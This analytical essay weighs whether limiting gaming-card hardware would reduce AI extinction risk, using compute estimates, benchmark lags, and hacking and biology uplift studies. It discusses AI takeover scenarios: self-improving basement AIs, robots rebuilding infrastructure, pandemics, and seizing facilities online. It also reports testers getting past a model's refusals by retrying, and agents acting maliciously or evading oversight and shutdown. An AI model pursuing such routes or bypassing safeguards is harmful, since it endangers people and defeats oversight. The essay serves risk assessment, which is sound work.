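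Defence is likely to work better against hacking than against engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligence. Once an AI has written a software fix, millions of computers can install it within hours. A vaccine still has to be manufactured and delivered to billions of people, however quickly an AI designs it. Humans also have weaknesses that machines lack. An AI does not need to breathe, so it could poison the atmosphere and leave people dependent on sealed buildings and filtered air to survive. Good defences could therefore remove much of the case for restricting hardware that rests on hacking, but less of the case that rests on the other two threats.

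Early detection would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would require defenders to know what people do on their home computers. Opponents of restriction who dislike intrusive policing might object to this at least as much as to a limit on graphics cards.

### A limit that leaves room only for dangerous AI

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* makes a different objection, that a lower limit on hardware can be more dangerous than a higher one. The paper assumes that any AGI needs some minimum amount of hardware, and that an ethical AGI, meaning one that can choose actions that don't harm others, needs more. This is because somebody could simplify the smallest possible ethical AGI by removing abilities, such as working out which atoms other beings are using before taking them.

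If this is right, there is a gap between the two amounts, and a limit inside the gap would leave enough hardware for people to build an unethical AGI but not an ethical one. A government that lowered its limit from above the gap to inside it would remove the only safe possibility. The author grants that the gap might not exist if ethics is easy to add to an AGI, or if AGIs work it out for themselves.

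One commenter on *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* objected that the gap makes no practical difference, because if the limit allows any superintelligence at all, everyone dies, whether or not a safe one would also fit within it. The author answered that the gap matters if there is some chance, say 10%, of surviving a superintelligence built by someone who doesn't know how to make it safe. The commenter thought the chance was infinitesimal.

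Another commenter argued that the gap changes as research advances. An ethical AI might need a thousand times as much hardware as an unethical one today, but only twice as much once scientists better understand the inner workings of AI models. The author had been thinking of the least hardware each could ever need with any technology, which would be fixed. Regulators have to deal with existing methods, so the commenter's version is more useful to them. It also gives them a reason to support safety research while a limit is in force.

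The objection has a larger weakness, which the author touches on in a footnote. Even if every AGI in the gap would be unethical, a lower limit makes it less likely that anyone builds one. Suppose that under a high limit there is a 50% chance that someone builds an AGI, and a 90% chance that it is unethical. The chance of an unethical AGI is then 45%. If a lower limit cuts the chance of anyone building an AGI to 5%, the chance of an unethical one is only 5%, even though any AGI built would certainly be unethical. With these figures, the lower limit would be worse only if the chance of someone building an AGI stayed above 45%. The gap is therefore mainly an argument against limits that do little to prevent AGI.

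### A model with three ranges

A simple model with invented figures can show how much these claims matter. It divides the minimum hardware into three ranges. In the low range, one home machine is enough, so a restriction comes too late. In the high range, only a data centre is enough, so restricting home hardware prevents nothing. In the middle range, a builder needs more hardware than a household owns but less than a data centre holds, perhaps a few dozen to a few thousand gaming cards. A restriction could stop a builder from getting that many.

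The benefit of a restriction, measured as a reduction in the chance of extinction, is then

chance of the middle range × chance that someone would act × share prevented.

The second factor is the chance that, without a restriction, somebody would use consumer hardware to cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The third is the share of those cases that the restriction would prevent. The table starts with one set of guesses and then changes one number at a time.

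| Assumption | Middle range | Someone would act | Share prevented | Benefit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| The middle range is very unlikely | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nearly every builder evades the restriction | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.075 |
| Large projects almost always arrive first | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

People who think the situation is hopeless set the first or the last factor close to zero. Those who say the necessary method is already public, or soon will be, believe the minimum is in the low range, which leaves little chance that it is in the middle range. Those who say there are too many machines, or that one builder is enough, believe a restriction would prevent almost nothing. The argument that large projects arrive first affects the second factor instead, and doesn't depend on whether governments could enforce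 a restriction.

None of these reductions by itself makes a restriction worthless. A benefit of 0.2 percentage points would save 16 million of the world's 8 billion people on average. If the restriction cost $1 trillion, that would be $62,500 per life. The cost would reach $10 million per life only if the benefit fell to 0.00125 percentage points. A critic who rejects restriction on cost alone therefore needs to show that one factor is extremely small or that several are fairly small.

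The starting guesses are probably generous, however. A 50% chance that somebody would cause extinction with home hardware is very high, given how far ahead companies are. The formula also leaves out any harm a restriction might do. Some critics expect limits on hardware to push researchers towards methods that need less of it. If this raised the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, it would cancel the benefit in the second row of the table.

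The minimum hardware also falls from one range to the next over time. Suppose a fatal AI currently requires 100,000 H100s, which on paper are as fast as 470,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, it would fall to 1,000 cards in about five and a half years, and to a single card a little over six years after that. A restriction on gaming cards would be unnecessary for roughly the first five years and useless after the twelfth.

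Cheaper chips would shorten the useful period. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. If gaming cards followed the same trend, cheaper chips and better methods together would cut the cost of the necessary hardware from $2 million, the price of 1,000 cards, to $2,000 in less than five years. Halting progress in chips would extend that time by a year and a half. Halting research into better methods would extend it further, because they account for about three quarters of the yearly fall in this example.

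Opponents and supporters of restriction can therefore each be right at different times. If the minimum keeps falling, a restriction on gaming cards can only give people a few years to redesign chips or learn to make superintelligence safe. The restriction would be permanently useful only if the minimum stopped falling somewhere in the middle range.

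## Estimates of the least hardware a dangerous AI needs

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can measure how little hardware one needs. Researchers usually base their estimates on the human brain, because it is known to have general intelligence. A computer that could do everything the brain does would be enough for human-level AI, although a better design might need less hardware.

The conversions below express these estimates as numbers of gaming cards, using the RTX 5090's top 16-bit speed without sparsity, about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

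### Carlsmith's four methods

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, or about five RTX 5090s, is enough to perform any mental task a brain can. He put the chance that this requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s, or nearly five million cards, at under 10%. Both figures assume that somebody has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

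Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections (synapses). Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, equivalent to between a twentieth of a gaming card and about 480 cards. He thinks the range probably also covers the changes in the brain that make up learning, but he is much less sure of this.

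Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose work computers can already do. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that classifies photographs, uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. A person can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that rate the network would use 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that this task occupies 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he calls his inputs "very made-up". Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, range more widely, from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

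The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The limit isn't strict, because the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP, but several experts told Carlsmith they were confident the real requirement is far lower. His last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One calculation gives 10^14 FLOP/s or less and another gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, though he had not checked either.

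Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge, though a better engineer might use fewer. He also warns that the experts who agreed to speak to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He adds that FLOP/s alone can't determine which computers would be enough, because how much memory a computer has and how fast it can read it also matter.

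### Byrnes's case for one gaming PC

Byrnes gives 75% odds that one gaming PC could run an AI as inventive as von Neumann, based on the low end of Carlsmith's range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues for 10^14 synapses, a firing rate closer to 0.1 than 1 per second, and 1 FLOP per signal. He is willing to divide the result by roughly 100 because software doesn't have to imitate neurons. He compares simulating a brain to simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers, which takes a laptop far longer than multiplying them directly. He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, and settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which is about half the speed of an RTX 5090.

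The card must also hold what the AI knows. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB. He reasoned that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be compressed to 100 GB and still contain about 100 times as much general knowledge as any person, so one person's general knowledge would take up about 1 GB. He supposed that this knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which puts the whole cortex at 10 GB. Aiming check gives a similar figure, since someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. An RTX 4090, the best gaming card at the time, could read all 10 GB 100 times a second, which Byrnes considered very likely fast enough for thinking at human speed.

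In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He did not change his odds, saying that they already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 GB is too much for one gaming card. It would need four RTX 5090s, which together could read it about 70 times a second. One card might still be enough if, as Byrnes suspects, most memories are inactive at any moment, since the PC could keep those in its slower main memory.

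Some readers thought his figures far too low. One pointed out that graphics cards reach full speed only when they multiply complete grids of numbers, whereas most possible connections between the brain's neurons don't exist. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the requirement to 10^17 FLOP/s, about 480 RTX 5090s. A computer engineer estimated that 68 terabytes of memory would be needed, one byte for each of 68 trillion connections. That is as much memory as 2,100 of the cards have. Byrnes replied that existing models handle language, speech and images with 100 to 100,000 times less memory. This is good evidence that software needn't copy the brain connection by connection, but it doesn't show how much memory an AI would need to do original science.

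Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensated with much more hardware. His probability rises only to 85% for a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033, even if the AI is allowed to run at a fifth of human speed.

### Estimates below the brain

Evolution did not shape the brain for science, so the true minimum could be much lower. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. He thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow would outdo humans at science if it were designed for it.

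Yudkowsky thinks the weakest machine on which people could get a human-level AI to run is a home computer from 1995, which would be less than a millionth as fast as an RTX 5090 graphics card. He believes a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level AI on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this because a 286 can use only 16 MB of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold what such an AI would need to know about the world.

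Yudkowsky also rejects the brain as a guide to how much computation AGI needs. In a transcript from late 2021, he and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discuss whether learning more about AI would make comparisons with biology look better or worse. Yudkowsky points out that brains and computers use such different amounts of electricity, for such different reasons, that nobody could work out one from the other, and he expects the same of computation. He says he has specific ideas about how to build AGI but won't describe them, since correct ones would help people build it. Ngo replies that details can also count against Yudkowsky's view. Ngo had once thought the rapid rise of humans was a good reason to expect a rapid rise of AI, until he looked into how much of the human rise was due to culture.

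If Yudkowsky is right about biology, Carlsmith's range could be too high or too low. Yudkowsky's own low figures have no published derivation, so they add little to the case for a low minimum.

Josh Cogliati, who also wrote *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, sorts real machines by how dangerous they seem. He does this in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a draft that became his paper *Memory and FLOPS Hardware Limits to Prevent AGI*. The draft rates a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as almost certainly safe because an ordinary vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in its memory. It rates a Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer, as probably safe because programmers have had that much power on their desks since the late 1990s and have not made an AGI with it. Cogliati can't place the Raspberry Pi 4B, a tiny hobbyist computer, but thinks thousands of them together would probably be dangerous.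 He rates IBM's 2011 computer Watson as probably dangerous and the ten fastest supercomputers as almost certainly dangerous. In a later blog post, Cogliati (2025) says he would gladly trade his PC for one with half a megabyte of memory if that would remove such risks.

His case against Watson seems to rest partly on a mistake. He calculates that Watson could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, in under a year. That implies a training run of about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, but GPT-3, which is only slightly larger, took around 3 × 10^23. A run the size of GPT-3's would take Watson over a century.

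| Estimate | FLOP/s | Equivalent in RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Cogliati: Cray-1, probably safe | 1.6 × 10^8 | less than a millionth |
| Cogliati: Raspberry Pi 4B, unknown | 1.35 × 10^10 | 1/16,000 |
| Carlsmith: low end of main range | 10^13 | 1/20 |
| Cogliati: Watson, probably dangerous | 8 × 10^13 | 0.4 |
| Byrnes: upper bound | 10^14 | 0.5 |
| Carlsmith: central figure | 10^15 | 5 |
| Cogliati: top supercomputer, almost certainly dangerous | 6 × 10^16 | 290 |
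| Carlsmith: high end of main range | 10^17 | 480 |
| Metaculus forecasters, January 2023 | 3 × 10^17 | 1,400 |
| Carlsmith: over 90% likely to be enough | 10^21 | 4.8 million |

The table compares only speed and doesn't account for differences in numerical precision. Watson had more memory than 500 gaming cards combined. The Metaculus figure, which Byrnes reports, is the median prediction of 108 people on that forecasting site for the speed needed to run a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks some of them expected today's kind of language model to reach human level by being made larger, without important new ideas.

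### Why training estimates are so much higher

The table covers only running an AI that has already been trained. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The hardware needed to match the brain's speed is therefore a poor guide to the computation needed to produce an AI that thinks as well as a brain.

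Human learning also provides a basis for estimating the computation needed for training. Byrnes estimates that growing from a baby into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP at his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% of a card's top speed, the rate Dean assumed for data centres, 24 RTX 5090s could do this in a year. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, which would take about 380 cards a year. Both amounts fall in the middle range, between a household and a data centre, where a restriction on gaming cards might stop someone from training such an AI.

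Extrapolating from language models gives much higher estimates. In March 2025, Forethought assumed that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, on the assumption that the jump from GPT-4 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That would occupy 38 million RTX 5090s for a year. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky attacked an Open Philanthropy estimate that comes to the same total. That estimate was for a network roughly as big as the brain, performing 10^16 operations per step for 10^13 steps. The number of steps was based on how language models improve with more training. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. If each second counts as a step, people learn in a ten-thousandth as many steps, which accounts for most of the gap between the two kinds of estimate.

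Nobody has a settled explanation for why people need so little practice. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests that a network as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years, but humans die long before then. Byrnes sees some truth in this but suspects that the brain mainly learns differently from language models. If so, a new method could greatly reduce the computation needed for training. If the brain instead learns quickly because evolution did much of the tuning, somebody would have to repeat that tuning. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error, but neither lifetime figure includes the computation used in failed attempts.

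In principle, training an AI could eventually take less computation than a human brain performs during childhood. Forethought estimates that better software could eventually cut the computation needed by a factor of 10^9 to 10^15, with a middle estimate of 10^12. Applied to Forethought's hypothetical GPT-6, the middle estimate leaves 10^17 FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could perform in about 20 minutes. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and it covers only what is physically possible. Software progress could stall long before reaching that limit, and the model might not fit in the card's memory.

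Byrnes doubts that high training costs would protect anyone for long. He expects the weights of any AGI to end up on the dark web eventually, and people could then change its aims with a little extra training, which takes far less hardware than training a model from scratch. In that case, the table's estimates for running an AI would matter most, and many of them are for hardware a household could buy. But someone would first have to train the AGI in a data centre and fail to keep its weights secure.

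### A brain in a box

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an old scenario associated with Yudkowsky, the "brain in a box in a basement". A small team builds an unimpressive AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little hardware. Unless someone has already made a breakthrough in safety, the AI doesn't care at all whether humans survive. In this scenario, a few gaming cards could be enough to cause human extinction, without a data centre.

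The scenario depends on a method that nobody has found. Sceptics say that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but points to wheeled suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat, which people could have invented many years earlier. These are weak precedents, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. But most of the money in AI goes into language models, and researchers busy improving those could overlook a different method.

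Another sceptic notes that neuroscientists have studied the brain for generations without discovering how it produces intelligence, and sees no reason to expect the answer within ten years. A defender of the scenario replies that experiments on the right scale have only just become affordable. The defender estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the defender gives AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if progress with language models stalls.

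Byrnes points out that people run far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group, rather than a big company, might discover the method and develop it on whatever machines it had.

A basement may not hold enough hardware for an AI to defeat humanity. One critic supposes that matching a single person takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that defeating humanity takes the brainpower of 10 billion people. On those assumptions, the AI would need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts of electricity, far more than anyone could supply. But an AI might not have to outthink everybody. Byrnes believes that one or a few AGIs at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic.

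An AI that wanted to go on existing would also need hardware to keep the power on and replace its own parts once humans were gone. Byrnes imagines one surviving server, a solar panel and a remote-controlled robot that builds a second robot from scrap, and the two then build more. He admits that the plan would fail if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs. An AI that needed that much hardware would have a reason to keep people alive, at least for a while. Low hardware needs therefore make extinction more likely, because more people could build the AI and because it would depend less on humans afterwards.

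Small hardware might also become dangerous only after large hardware does. One writer suggests that companies may need about 10^29 FLOP to make a first, clumsy AGI, which could then do enough research to design one that runs on an RTX 2070, a much older gaming card. In that case, the critical decisions would be about the data centre that trained the first AGI.

### Forecasts of cheap AGI

Haiku (2025), a Metaculus user, asked forecasters there, *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* A play-money betting site opened a market on the same question. An AGI counts only if the hardware and electricity cost at most $100,000 in 2025 dollars, individuals can buy the hardware, and the developers don't rent computers over the internet. The developers may start from somebody else's open-weight model if it isn't already an AGI. The $100,000 limit doesn't include salaries or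 earlier experiments.

In November 2025 the Metaculus forecast was 5%, from 13 people. The play-money market had been at 54% in July, after very little trading. With so few participants, one or two confident people can move either number a long way, and the large gap between the two suggests that neither is reliable.

The rules also make the forecasts hard to apply to extinction risk. The question becomes void if AI kills or disempowers humanity before anyone meets the conditions, so the percentages exclude futures in which a large company's AI causes the disaster first. At the launch price, $100,000 would buy about 50 RTX 5090s, so an AGI could meet every condition and still need far more than one gaming card to train.

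## What AI models can do on a home computer today

A hobbyist who could never train a powerful model may still be able to run one. How capable a model they can run depends first on how much memory their graphics card has, and then on how fast the card can read that memory.

### Fitting a model onto one card

In the usual 16-bit format, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, so it would need two RTX 5090 graphics cards, which have 32 GB of memory each. Owners can fit it on one card by rounding the parameters to 4-bit numbers, a technique called quantisation. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Small groups of parameters share a scaling factor that sets how far apart those 16 values lie, and storing these factors brings the total to slightly more than half a byte per parameter. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes, which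 reduces the model to 16.2 GB.

The card also has to store a record of the text so far, so that the model doesn't process it all again for each new word. The length of a text is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI allows about 7.1 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens, and another 2.1 GB for the software that runs the model. The total is

16.2 + 7.1 + 2.1 = 25.4 GB,

which fits. On the same assumptions, the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold has about 40 billion parameters, and the limit for the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, is about 27 billion. Coarser rounding would make room for bigger models, but their answers would get noticeably worse.

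Long tasks use up the spare memory quickly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. The record of the text then takes about 16 GB, and the 30-billion-parameter model no longer fits unless the owner compresses the record. Agents, models that use other software to carry out a task in many steps, can need far more memory. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a locally run model handled more than 131,000 tokens in a single request on eight of thirteen attempts. By Epoch AI's estimate, the record alone would then take over 100 GB, though some models store it more compactly.

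Speed is less of a problem. A card that reads 1,792 GB a second can read a 16.2 GB model about 110 times a second, so the model can write up to 110 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. Some models run faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but all the parameters must be in memory because the next token may use any of them. If a model is slightly too big for the card's memory, the computer can keep part of it in its slower main memory.

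In the power-electronics experiment, the local model generated 22 tokens a second on one task and a cloud model generated 55. Successful runs took a median of 121 minutes locally and 23 minutes in the cloud, partly because the local model generated more tokens. The delay would inconvenience an engineer with a deadline, but it would hardly stop someone willing to leave a computer running for a week.

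### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best open models that fit on one gaming card lagged behind frontier models, the most capable of the day. For each benchmark, or standard test, it fitted one trend line to the scores of the small open models and another to those of the frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
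|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between the answers of two models | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. The best frontier model in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4, scored 87%.

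Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The table partly supports this, because the lag is longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to tune for. Similarly, in one comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

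Tests that combine many small models can exaggerate their abilities even more. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), choosing the best of more than 20 local models for each question beat choosing the best of three frontier models on reasoning benchmarks. The paper attributes this to selection, since one of 20 different models often happens to get a question right. A person at home doesn't know in advance which one will. The paper also found that local models did better at chat than at reasoning, and that questions in technical fields such as engineering and the life sciences more often needed a frontier model.

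As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* list included no newer edition of the gaming-card measurement. Epoch AI's more recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including those that only a data centre can run. It estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026.

If the lag of 6 to 12 months for gaming cards still holds, the best home models of November 2026 match frontier models from between November 2025 and May 2026. At least one practitioner expects slower progress. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about running AI on personal machines, Osman (2026) predicts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from June 2026, in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. Both figures are uncertain, because the lag estimate is old and the 18-month figure is one person's forecast.

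### Hacking

Benchmarks in science and general knowledge don't measure how much harm a model could do. Hacking is easier to test directly, because researchers can build a practice network and let a model attack it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

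The upper figure comes from tests on simulated networks. In one test, the model attacks a simulated company with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The simulated company had no staff or software defending it, so a real company with good security would be harder to attack.

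AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability with two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. The Decoder reports that a later British and American test found the open-weight model Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the leading models, and that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

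The models in these tests are far too large for most home machines. Osman counts GLM-5.2 among the largest open models, and his forecast concerns a future, smaller model with the same ability. For now, someone who wanted to attack a company with GLM-5.2 would normally run it in a data centre, so restricting gaming cards would not prevent the attack. At the developer's advertised price, one long attack on AISI's simulated network costs about $46, much less than a gaming card.

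Skilled people can already do serious damage with open-weight models. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. There is little sign so far that this capability has affected ordinary people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports no detectable increase between June and September 2026 polls in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the polls were only three months apart, and polls of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

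### Biology

A biological attack could kill far more people than most hacking, but the attacker would also have to do physical work in a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that AI models outperformed experts with doctorates at planning and troubleshooting experiments. That result doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the models' advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Each person had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, with no instructions beyond safety training. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA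 and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and reached more of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the AI models, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

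This is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but much less informative about anyone else. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trained biologist might benefit more, since experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. Newer models also make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, such as suggesting the wrong DNA sequences. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face obstacles they didn't.

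Nobody in the trial used a model running on a home computer. But if home models trail by 6 to 12 months, they matched the trial's first models on test scores between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much a model running on a gaming card could help a beginner in late 2026. It may overestimate that help, because small models are often weaker in practice than their scores suggest.

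### Catastrophe and extinction

Many estimates of AI risk count disasters far smaller than extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm to civilisation in less tangible ways. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, and a million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people worldwide. These percentages therefore can't be used as the probability of extinction in an argument about restricting gaming cards.

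In a 2025 report, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for ways an AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, without considering whether it would want to.

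The team concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. RAND considered this a plausible but very difficult route to extinction.

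Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them manufactured without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team thinks an AI would have to meet four requirements to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. A human user could give a home model the goal. The other three requirements are much harder to meet from a home computer, because running a model there doesn't give it control of chemical factories or power stations. But an AI that started on a home computer could still try to gain control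 of these facilities over the internet, so the requirements limit the danger from weak models more than from a superintelligence.

A commenter raised a similar objection in response to a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such dangers. The commenter argued that once an AI had taken control of the world, it could order some people to kill others or have them build weapons under a false pretext, and could take as long as it liked. This is a good reason not to treat isolated survivors as permanently safe. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the difficult part for any model that runs on a gaming card in 2026.

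Even frontier models don't seem able to cause humanity to lose control yet. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems can't do so without getting much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, so this could change. For now, models that fit on one graphics card are weaker than the systems covered in the report.

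Vermeer concludes that extinction is possible but that a shutdown of AI development would sacrifice too many benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and watch more closely for new diseases. These measures would help wherever an AI was running and would also protect people from disasters unrelated to AI.

### Weights already published and cards already sold

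AISI points out that if a published model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, its developer can't withdraw it, because copies may already be running where nobody can monitor them. The model's safeguards are little help either. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

A ban on selling new gaming cards would leave all of these copies in circulation, and the existing cards would disappear slowly. If a tenth of them broke each year, more than half would still work after six years. Owners would presumably also take better care of their cards if they couldn't replace them.

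The remaining cards would keep getting more useful as developers published better models. In October 2023, the small model Mistral 7B scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. By June 2025, Magistral Small scored 64%. Both fit on an RTX 4090, so somebody who owned that card in 2023 could run the newer model without buying anything. To stop such gains, governments would have to prevent developers from publishing stronger models, as some campaigners propose. Falling training costs would make that harder to enforce.

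A limit on new hardware could still matter for models too big for today's graphics cards. For example, governments could stop manufacturers from selling home machines with enough memory to run GLM-5.2. But if Osman is right, a smaller model will match GLM-5.2 on an existing RTX 5090 by about the end of 2027. The limit would then have delayed home use of models that capable by at most 18 months, during which anyone could have rented a server to run GLM-5.2.

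## Training powerful models on small or pooled machines

Nearly all the models that people run on gaming cards were trained in data centres. If governments stopped developers from publishing stronger models, home users would be limited to the ones they already had, unless they could train new ones themselves. Better methods might make it possible to train them on a single machine, or many owners might pool their machines over the internet.

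### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to the same level of ability. At a rate of 3x a year, a model that takes 300 machines to train this year would take 100 next year.

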